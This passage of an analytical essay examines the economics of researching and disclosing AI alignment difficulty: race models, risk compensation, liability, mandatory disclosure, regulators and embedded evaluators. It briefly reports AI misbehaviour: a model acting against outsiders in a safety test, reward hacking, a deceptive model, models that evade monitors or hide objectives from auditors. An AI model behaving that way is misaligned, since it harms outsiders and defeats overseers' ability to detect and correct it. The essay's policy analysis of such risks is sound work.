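Here m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss, and if m is very large, the slightest lead decides it. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness and enmity are both high. In their main example, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once m passes about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning.

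They give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when Americans found out the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Openness might have prevented that race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was close behind, and the Space Race began.

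Both models are about knowledge of capabilities, not knowledge of how hard it is to make the technology safe, so applying them to alignment difficulty is an inference. Competitors learn who is ahead from news about capabilities, whereas news about difficulty shows how dangerous it is for anyone to rush. The inference is more reliable when news about difficulty also shows who is ahead, for example because one company's safety method turns out to work and its rival's doesn't.

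A closer match is the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If the disaster rate is constant while the leader is ahead of safety, two cutoffs determine what the firms can settle on:

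- below (1 − g) × (α − β), they can't sustain joint restraint once they have caught up with safety research
- between the cutoffs, they may either race or hold back together
- above (1 − g) × α, racing whatever happens is no longer stable, but holding back is

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Firms that learn the disaster rate is 0.3 will race, and firms that learn it is 1.2 can sustain restraint. This supports the two-developer game's predictions about what each finding would lead to. But it doesn't show that ignorance would be better, because the firms in the model know the danger from the start.

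### When alignment looks easy

Good news about alignment might make people take more risks. Economists call this risk compensation, and the standard example is a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, who argued that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to a single AI company with no rivals:

expected payoff = P(survival) × (C + k)

C stands for how capable the company makes its AI and how widely it deploys it, and k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The chance of survival falls as C rises and increases with the amount of safety work, S. Suppose the chance is exp(−C ÷ S), which has these properties, and k is 1. The company then does best by choosing C = S − 1:

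| Safety work (S) | Capabilities chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |

More safety work makes the company better off and a catastrophe more likely. This result assumes that greater capabilities always bring further gains. If the gains have a limit, safety work may raise the risk at first and lower it later. For example, if aircraft were still as dangerous as the first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once aircraft were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer.

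Competition can produce the same effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states racing to deploy a risky technology. If competitors are not using the riskiest versions, making those versions safer leads them to take more risks, which offsets the safety benefit and may outweigh it. This also happens in the two-developer game. At even odds, rushing carries an average catastrophe risk of 40%, which is enough to deter both developers. If a new technique cuts that to 30%, both rush, and the actual risk rises from zero to 30%.

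However, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. Firms in that model run no risk if they develop no faster than safety research advances, so the faster it advances, the less they gain by racing ahead of it. The effect of safety work on risk may therefore depend on whether it makes rushing less dangerous, which encourages rushing, or lets careful developers move faster, which discourages it.

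News that alignment is easy might make people less careful, as a new safety technique can, but without making any system safer. Companies could move researchers and computing power away from safety, and governments could drop rules they had planned. In the two-developer game, a penalty of just over 0.2 for rushing would keep both developers careful if they knew alignment was easy, but the news that makes the penalty necessary would also weaken support for it. An easy problem can still require months of work, and people might skip that work after hearing the news.

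There is still a good case for publishing such news, because excessive fear also does harm. People might lose the benefits of AI for years, or give a coalition dangerous powers to enforce a halt they don't need. The details could also make it easier to be careful. If alignment is easy because a certain kind of training works, rivals can copy that training. Suppose this lowers the payoff from rushing alone from 1.5 to 1.2, because a careful developer no longer falls so far behind. In an easy world, rushing alone would then be worth only 0.96, so both developers could stay careful. Good news is therefore safest when researchers publish the method along with it.

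### Reassurance from a weak test

Real evidence will be less reliable than the laboratory's announcement. The table shows what happens in the two-developer game, at even odds, when both developers see the result of a safety test and interpret it correctly.

| Test | Chance of a pass in an easy world | Chance of a pass in a hard world | Average payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
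| No test | – | – | 1 | 0% |
| Weak | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.79 | 21% |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10% |

The moderate test does the most harm. A pass is more than twice as probable in an easy world as in a hard one, which is just strong enough evidence to make both developers rush. But models in hard worlds still pass quite often. The weak test does no harm because a pass changes nobody's behaviour.

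Developers may also put too much trust in a test. In the risk compensation model, suppose the company has done two units of safety work but believes it is as safe as if it had done four. It will choose a capability level of 3 instead of 1, and its chance of survival will fall from 61% to 22%.

Even developers who know that a test is poor may rely on it because they expect everyone else to. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) summarises a 2002 result by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, who showed that new public information can make people's actions less suited to the facts if they have good private information and want to coordinate strongly enough. For example, a company whose own researchers have found serious problems with a model might still release it after it scores well on a public benchmark, because the company expects rivals to release their models on the basis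 of their own scores.

Secrecy would not solve this, because companies would still rely on the same tests and fewer outsiders could find the flaws. METR, for instance, had to see Anthropic's internal report before it could warn that the company's methods might miss a higher level of risk. Researchers can make false reassurance less likely by publishing, with each test result, how often the test misses problems they have planted.

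### When alignment looks hard

Researchers disagree about whether learning that alignment is hard would make developers more careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race to build superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states believe losing control would be bad enough, a mutual pause becomes stable, and if they believe it would be worse still, pausing is best for each state whatever the other does. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the players race however large the catastrophe would be.

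The two-developer game can produce either result. When alignment is known to be hard, a developer that trusts its rival to be careful gets a payoff of 1 by being careful and 0.6 by rushing. A developer that expects its rival to rush gets 0.2 by being careful and 0.4 by rushing, because it faces the same catastrophe either way. So learning that alignment is hard might change nothing if each developer already expects the other to rush. Carlsmith warns that such pessimism about rivals can be self-fulfilling.

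Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond more to their rivals than to the danger itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices of unsafe development depended on their position in the race and on what had happened in earlier rounds. Their attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not significantly predict those choices. A simplified game is weak evidence about companies and governments, but if they behave similarly, proof that alignment is hard would work best alongside evidence that rivals are slowing down.

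Bad news can also drive out only the people who take it seriously. Roussel and colleagues identify one case in which a leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and races. Companies could behave in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four companies are equally likely to build the first dangerous system. If one of the two careful companies builds it, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and if one of the two reckless ones does, it is 25%. The overall chance is 15%. If both careful companies drop out, it rises to 25%, unless their departure makes the others more careful.

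Fewer competitors can reduce the pressure to rush. In *Racing to the Precipice*, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 53% to 42% when capabilities are public, enmity is 1 and µ = 2. But the teams in that model differ only in capability. If the most careful company leaves, the benefit of having one fewer competitor must outweigh the loss of its care for the risk to fall.

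Researchers who resign because they think alignment is hard raise a similar problem, since they may leave less worried colleagues in charge of safety. Resigning can also do good if outsiders learn something from it that the company had not told them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, for example, drew public attention to AI risk. A researcher deciding whether to leave should therefore consider who would take over the work and whether anyone outside would act on the warning.

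The case for publishing is stronger for bad news than for good news, because governments and companies need time to respond to bad news. If it were kept secret, only the few people who already know would decide how to respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race is itself likely to promote secrecy, which makes robust public debate about the risks harder.

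### Agreements before the answer

Two developers that don't know who would win a race may both want to avoid it. Suppose alignment is easy and a race would give the winner 1.6 and the loser 0.4, each multiplied by the 0.8 chance of survival. If each developer is equally likely to win, each expects 0.8 from racing and would rather agree to be careful and get 1. Suppose a study then reveals which developer has the better safety method and would win. That developer expects 1.28 from racing and has no reason to sign an agreement, while its rival expects 0.32 and wants one even more than before.

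This is like trying to buy fire insurance after everyone has learned which house will burn down. As *Relational Communication* notes, Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1971 that giving people more public information can make them worse off. The developers could still save the agreement if the one behind paid its rival 0.3 to sign, which would leave it with 0.7. But such payments would be hard to arrange between hostile states, and a company might doubt that its rival would pay.

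Agreeing on how to share the gains would be easier before anyone knows who will make them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such an agreement to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Suppose that in the original two-developer game, a developer that rushes alone must hand over slightly more than half of its extra 0.5. Rushing alone in an easy world would then yield slightly less than 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so both developers could stay careful after hearing that alignment is easy, and publishing the answer would no longer do harm.

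An early agreement can also have the wrong terms. The game assumes that neither developer loses anything by being careful if both are, but strict safety rules would delay useful products, and nobody would want to keep them for decades if alignment proved easy. The developers could avoid this by agreeing on a different response to each possible finding. They would need to do so before the findings start to favour one of them, and the agreement would have to be enforceable. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that ways to make binding commitments can improve welfare in some environments, but not in all.

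### Hazards of the research itself

Experiments can cause harm before anyone publishes the results. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a study of high-security biological laboratories that found about one accidental infection per 100 person-years of full-time work. AI experiments have had accidents too. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, for example, Claude Mythos 5 acted against outsiders. Level 7 of Martin's scale calls for experiments on models that can defeat checks on their internal activity, and those would be more dangerous still.

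Nick Bostrom's 2011 typology of information hazards covers harm from spreading true information. The harm can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or from a general idea, such as the fact that a certain weapon is possible. It can also come from drawing attention to one well-known fact among many. Research on alignment difficulty could produce all three. A paper that shows how a model evades its monitors might include prompts or training data that anyone could reuse. Even without those details, other people would learn that the method works and is worth trying. Published tests could also end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise them.

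These hazards are a better reason to withhold certain details than to withhold findings. For example, a government deciding whether to slow down AI needs to know that one of four auditing teams missed a model's hidden objective, but not how to train such a model. Other researchers need the method to check the result, so the laboratory could share it with a few independent groups that have good security. But outsiders would have to trust those groups, and the people most likely to doubt an alarming result may be the least willing to trust them.

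### Safer ways to disclose

A laboratory can reduce the harm by publishing bad news immediately and holding good news back until rules or a shared safety method are in place. But this works only while other people don't expect the laboratory to have an answer, because after that its silence suggests good news. In the two-developer game at even odds, suppose everyone knows that the laboratory would announce a hard world as soon as it found one. Once there is a better than even chance that the laboratory has an answer, its silence lowers the probability of a hard world below one-third, and both developers rush.

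The laboratory could instead give everything to an independent evaluator that publishes only part of it. Suppose a hard world has a probability of 0.2, so both developers rush if they hear nothing. The evaluator issues a certificate under a standard strict enough that half of easy worlds meet it and no hard world does. If it issues the certificate, the developers know the world is easy and rush. If it doesn't, the probability of a hard world rises to one-third, which is just enough to make them careful. The average payoff is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.92, compared with 0.84 under full disclosure, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 16% to 8%.

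Nobody has to lie for this to work, because the developers know the standard. A regulator that approves only systems with a very strong safety case would have a similar effect. However, the evaluator would have to keep its detailed results secret, so outsiders couldn't check its work. One leak could also return the developers to full disclosure.

Openness about what each company is building is less likely to backfire. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can hide new models before deploying them. When the danger is intermediate, firms can keep holding back only if this lag is short enough. Otherwise, a firm could secretly speed up and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators such as METR to shorten the lag. If each company could see that its rivals were still being careful, it would have less reason to treat good news about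 alignment as the start of a race.

Even this kind of openness can do harm when trust is limited. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can stop permanently but learn only after a delay whether a rival has stopped. If the delay is long, they may race until a disaster occurs. A shorter delay makes stopping first more worthwhile, but it also tempts each firm to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. With intermediate trust, slightly faster monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early, and only much faster monitoring restores it. Developers that want to respond together to news about alignment should probably set up rapid monitoring before the news arrives.

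## Who gains from finding out, and who pays

The AI companies best placed to learn how hard alignment is may have little reason to find out, because they would pay for the research while most of the benefit would go to governments, rivals and everyone a catastrophe might harm. The funder in the three-world example didn't have this problem because it counted the whole reduction in risk as its own benefit.

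### When private value exceeds social value

The private value of information is its worth to the party that obtains it, and its social value is its worth to everyone affected. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that private value can be higher than social value. Economists had thought that private value was usually lower, because discoverers capture only part of the benefit of what they discover.

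In Hirshleifer's example, everyone in a community has a claim to 200 units of next year's corn if the year is good, which has a probability of 0.6, and to 80 units if it is bad. People can trade a claim to one unit in a good year for 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad year for 0.5.

Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. They can sell their 80 bad-year claims, which they know are worthless, for 40 units of today's corn, buy 133 more good-year claims, and end up with 333 units instead of 200. Their gain comes entirely from people who traded without knowing. If everyone learns the same thing, nobody will buy the bad-year claims, and everyone ends up with the 200 units they would have had anyway. The community should therefore pay nothing for a public announcement, even though an individual would pay a lot to learn the same thing in secret.

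The announcement is valuable to the community if people can change what they produce in response. Suppose each person can invest one unit of today's corn to produce either 25 extra units in a good year or 24 in a bad one. After an announcement that the year will be good, everyone chooses the 25 good-year units. But someone who knows this secretly will still choose the 24 bad-year units and sell claims to them, because at the old prices those claims sell for 12, while claims to the 25 useful units sell for only 7.5. So secret knowledge can be profitable without leading anyone to produce what will be useful.

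Hirshleifer also distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early news of something that will become known anyway, such as next year's weather, while discovery requires human effort. Learning how hard alignment is involves both. Researchers have to work to find the answer, but if companies keep building more capable systems, everyone may eventually find out from a disaster. Unlike the corn traders, people who learn early can change what they build. Public knowledge of alignment difficulty could therefore be worth far more to society than to whoever pays for it, and people will tend to produce too little of it.

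The opposite can happen when the knowledge mainly decides who gets rich or who wins. An investor who learned a week before everyone else that alignment is hard could make a fortune betting against AI companies, though a week's notice might do the world little good. A company might spend heavily to be first to show that its model is safe, to win customers from a rival whose model is just as safe. Hirshleifer notes one benefit of speculation. People who have placed their bets profit when prices move, so they want to publicise what they know.

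### A developer deciding on a release

Suppose releasing a new model earns its developer 10. With probability 0.2 the world is hard, and the release then does 100 of harm, of which the developer bears 20. A perfect test would show whether the world is hard. (These numbers are invented.)

Without the test, the developer expects a payoff of 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 from releasing the model, so it goes ahead. With the test, it would release the model only if alignment is not hard, which raises its expected payoff to 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the test is worth 8 − 6 = 2 to the developer.

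A planner who counts everyone's gains and losses expects 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 from a release without a test, and would forbid it, which yields 0. With the test, the planner can expect 8, so the test is worth 8. If nobody can forbid the release, it will go ahead unless the developer runs the test, and the test is then worth 8 − (−10) = 18 to society. A test that costs 5 would be well worth it to society, but the developer won't pay for it.

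Now suppose the developer bears only 5 of the harm. Releasing the model is profitable for the developer even in a hard world, so the test is worth nothing to it. If a bad result would also lead to a ban, the developer can expect 8 with the test and 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 9 without it, and would pay up to 1 to avoid the test. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the ban takes away the developer's option to release the model.

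| Harm the developer bears | What it does without the test | Value of the test to the developer | Value of the test to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, and nobody can impose a ban | Releases | 0 | 0 |
| 5, and a bad result brings a ban | Releases | −1 | 18 |
| 20 | Releases | 2 | 18 |
| 40 | Releases | 6 | 18 |
| 100 | Holds back | 8 | 8 |

The threat of a ban makes the test as valuable to society as it can be, but makes the developer want to avoid the test. An optimistic developer also values the test less. If it bears 20 of the harm but puts the probability of a hard world at 0.05 instead of 0.2, it will pay only 0.5 for the test.

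### Liability and insurance

One option, in the last row of the table, is to make developers pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed how this affects what people choose to learn. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, explain that in Shavell's analysis this rule leads to the socially best amount of investigation and care. Under a negligence rule, people pay only if they were not careful enough. Whether they investigate the right amount then depends on details such as whether a court can hold them responsible for not investigating.

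Strict liability would work less well for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage. A developer with assets of 20 can lose only 20, so the test is worth 2 to it even if it legally owes 100. After an AI takeover, there might be no courts to make it pay anything.

Insurance would help pay victims of smaller disasters, but it could also discourage investigation. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that someone who dislikes risk may refuse even free information about how dangerous their activity is. They might learn that they need expensive precautions and cover, when they could have paid an average premium and been covered either way. A law requiring AI companies to carry insurance might therefore need to make safety tests a condition of cover.

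### Having to publish

A government could instead require developers to publish whatever they learn about risk. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that such a requirement can discourage firms from investigating. Firms have more to gain from investigating when disclosure is voluntary, because they can advertise good results and hide bad ones. Customers will be somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, but they can't tell whether it is hiding something or never looked.

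Suppose the developer that bears 5 of the harm would earn an extra 3 by publishing a good result. The test is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the developer if it can hide a bad result, and 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 if it has to publish a bad result and accept a ban. If the test costs 2, the developer will run it and hide any bad result under the first rule, and will not run it under the second, so in a hard world it releases the model under both rules.

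Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms know, but voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more, so the public hears good news more often. (Under strict liability the choice doesn't matter in their model, because customers know they will receive compensation for any harm.) *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) is more favourable to mandatory disclosure by sellers. In that model, people who can keep quiet have too much incentive to gather information, so mandatory disclosure does some good by weakening it. In the release example, it does harm because the developer's incentive is already far too weak.

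Governments can avoid the problem by requiring the test as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell note that regulators already do this to a limited extent. US rules, for instance, require manufacturers to test mattresses against a flame for 30 minutes, but don't require a longer test or a test of whether the smoke is toxic. A rule like this works if regulators know which test to require. For alignment, nobody has a test that would settle the question, and a company required to run one particular test may not look any further.

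### Waiting for someone else to find out

Every developer benefits from knowing how hard alignment is, so each has a reason to let the others pay for the research. Suppose the test in the release example is worth 2 to each of four developers and costs 5. Together they would gain 8 from it, but none of them will buy it alone.

The developers might not run the test even if it cost only 1.5. Each would rather run it than go without, but would prefer that someone else ran it. If they all decide independently and in the same way, each will run the test with a probability of about 9%, and there is a 68% chance that nobody will. With two developers that chance is 56%, while a single developer would certainly run it. Having more developers who could run the test can therefore make it less likely that anyone does.

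*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) studies this problem when people experiment repeatedly and see each other's results. Free-riding is partly offset by a second effect: someone may experiment more now because good results would encourage others to experiment later, and everyone would learn from that. Free-riding is still the stronger effect.

It also leads people to give up too soon. In the earlier example of a risky option that takes two years on average to produce a breakthrough, a chooser with a discount rate of 50% stops when the chance that the option is good falls to 33%. Four such choosers acting as one would make breakthroughs four times as fast, so by the same formula they should continue until the chance falls to 17%. But Cripps and colleagues find that if each acts for itself, none will continue below 33%. They do better when they divide the work more fairly.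 By taking turns often enough, they can gather almost the right amount of information, but still too slowly, which is a serious problem if they have only a few years to use it.

These models describe waiting for good news, such as an alignment method that works. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) instead covers learning from failures. Its example is Airbus, which went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing several fires on Boeing's 787. In this model, people who can learn from each other are willing to try a risky technology at a point where someone alone would not. This helps them learn, and it harms no one else in the model because each user bears the harm from its own breakdowns. When AI systems fail, much of the harm may fall on outsiders, so the same effect could lead companies to take too many risks.

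A developer would have more reason to do the research if it could trade the results. *The IAEA Solution* analyses bargains in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. These bargains don't need perfect monitoring. But when the rewards for winning are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the laggard is neither too far behind the leader nor too close.

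### A firm and its regulator

Regulators can also look for harm themselves. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, ask how this affects what firms do. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. If the firm devotes a share p of its resources to investigation, it discovers any harm with probability p, and everyone learns the result. But the more it investigates, the less likely it is to develop the product.

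The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. If someone has established the harm, the regulator either bans the product or fines the firm for selling it. If not, it can investigate, at a cost, and may be able to ban the product without proof. The regulator cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profits, so it tends to be too cautious.

Figueroa and colleagues show that the right combination of fines, limits on the regulator's budget, and rules about bans without proof can make the regulator act efficiently. However, under any combination that does this, the firm spends nothing on investigation. The reason depends on how dangerous people expect the product to be:

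- If the expected harm is smaller than the total benefit to the firm and consumers, an efficient regulator allows the product while its harm is unknown. Evidence from the firm could only lead to a fine or a ban.
- If the expected harm is larger, an efficient regulator bans the product unless someone shows that it is safe enough. The firm could save its product by investigating. But the regulator, which ignores profits, will investigate enough only if it can take all the profit in fines, so the firm would save the product and earn nothing from it.

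Rules can get firms to investigate only by making the regulator less efficient, for instance by capping fines and letting it ban products without proof. This isn't always worthwhile. In one numerical example, the product's total benefit is 2, and consumers get half of it. When the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigation, but under the best available rules it spends nothing, because distorting the regulator's decisions would do more harm than good. When the expected harm is 1.65, the ideal share is 43%, and the firm spends 38% under the best rules.

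In the release example, the expected harm of 20 exceeds the benefit of 10. Suppose a regulator forbids the release unless the developer shows that the world is not hard, and lets it keep the whole 10 if it does. The test is then worth 8 to the developer, even if it bears only 5 of the harm. The same test was worth −1 under a rule that allows the release until someone finds a problem. Putting the burden of proof on the developer therefore seems the most direct way to make it want to know the answer. Figueroa and colleagues warn that such a rule can make firms investigate more than is good for society. It would also tempt firms to choose tests they expect to pass, but the model excludes this by assuming that investigation never misleads.

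Competition changes how much firms investigate. When two firms compete for a whole market, each becomes more likely to lose if it diverts resources from development. In the next table's example, a firm without a rival would spend 47.5% of its resources on investigation. The role of luck is the standard deviation of the random part of the contest, on a scale where each firm's total resources are 1.

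| Role of luck in who wins | Share each firm spends on investigation | Chance that at least one discovers the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 18% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 47% |
| 2 | 31% | 52% |

Each firm always investigates less than it would without a rival. But if luck matters enough, the public is more likely to learn about the harm with two firms than with one. Amodei says the leading AI companies are only a few months apart. They probably believe they would lose their place if they moved staff and computing power to safety. If so, they are near the top of the table, where Figueroa and colleagues think regulators must do most of the investigating.

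The model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that nobody can easily change the product after release, but developers can retrain an AI system. It also assumes that the product does no harm while the regulator investigates, and that firms can't hide what they find. An AI system might be dangerous before its release, when this regulator could do nothing.

### What developers publish

If these models fully explained how AI companies behave, the companies would investigate little and publish mostly good news. Some of their conduct fits this. Figueroa and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 90% of AI companies do no research into responsible AI. They also describe how OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, failed to provide it, and later disbanded the team.

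But leading companies also publish findings that count against their own models. Examples include Anthropic's study of reward hacking and the hacking incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI reported. Anthropic's stated motive, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to be publicly accountable for its decisions. Its 2023 plan for a world where alignment is hard also depends on publishing bad news.

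Self-interest could explain some of this. A company may disclose a hacking incident because the victims could reveal it anyway. Publishing a fault together with its remedy also shows off the company's skill, and evidence of a danger shared by all advanced models does little to put one company behind its rivals. A developer also has reason to look for faults that would hurt its own business. OpenAI, for example, scrapped a deceptive model, as one would expect of the developer that bears 20 of the harm, since releasing the model could have driven away customers.

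None of these findings would have forced a company to stop developing AI. The theory predicts that companies will be most reluctant to look for evidence that would force them to stop. Outsiders can't tell from the published record whether companies have been reluctant, because they don't know which studies the companies chose not to run.

There is better evidence that companies publish selectively. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report in which Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. In August 2026, the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. The public statement wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate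 was to two, which a government deciding how much time it had to prepare would have wanted to know.

### Public money and outside evaluators

Public funding is the usual remedy when everyone benefits from knowledge and nobody wants to pay for it. In the release example, the developer would not buy the test, but a government could spend 5 on it because it is worth 18 to society. State bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also have no revenue to lose from a bad result. The institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 showed that such bodies can find serious problems. But funding alone doesn't give them access to a company's unreleased models, training methods or internal reports.

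Outside evaluators can get that access if a company agrees. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people on the team have company equipment and can use Anthropic's internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. It thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

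This is a large change from METR's earlier reviews. For one of them, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluators worked from a draft of an internal review, five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A company can control what goes into documents and answers much more easily than what a colleague with access to its tools will notice.

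The public still sees much less than METR does. METR was free to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. That is a plausible concern for society as well as the company, since faster rivals might make a race more dangerous. But readers can't check whether it justifies each redaction.

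METR had also secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Without that right, readers could have mistaken the published evidence for the whole case. Redactions were less extensive in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

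OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. A company could leave the question it least wants answered out of the scope. A delay could also make a finding less useful, because people may need it years before the danger arrives. With several assessors, though, one may notice what another missed.

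These arrangements reduce what a company can hide, but they are voluntary, so a developer that wants to avoid a test can refuse to let evaluators in. The European Union's powers address this gap. Since August 2026, The Next Web reports, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

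If the Commission runs the test, it doesn't matter that the test is worth −1 to the developer. A fine also increases the share of the harm that the developer bears. In the release example, a fine that raised this share from 5 to 8 would change nothing, because the developer would still gain from releasing even in a hard world, while losing market access would remove the reason to release. But some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which could put tests on unreleased models beyond the Commission's reach, and those tests may provide the earliest evidence.

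The White House accord of September 2026 covers more companies than the arrangements with embedded evaluators. The companies that signed it, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. A careful company loses less by submitting to an audit if every other company faces one too.

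The accord is still a set of voluntary commitments, and an auditor that a company chooses and pays may hesitate to upset its client. Auditors will also mostly learn whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which is evidence about its competence. A company could pass every check and still have dangerously misaligned models, because a control can work as written and be too weak for the problem. To learn how hard alignment is, someone would also have to pay for research that no audit standard requires, such as planting flaws in advanced models and measuring how often auditors miss them.
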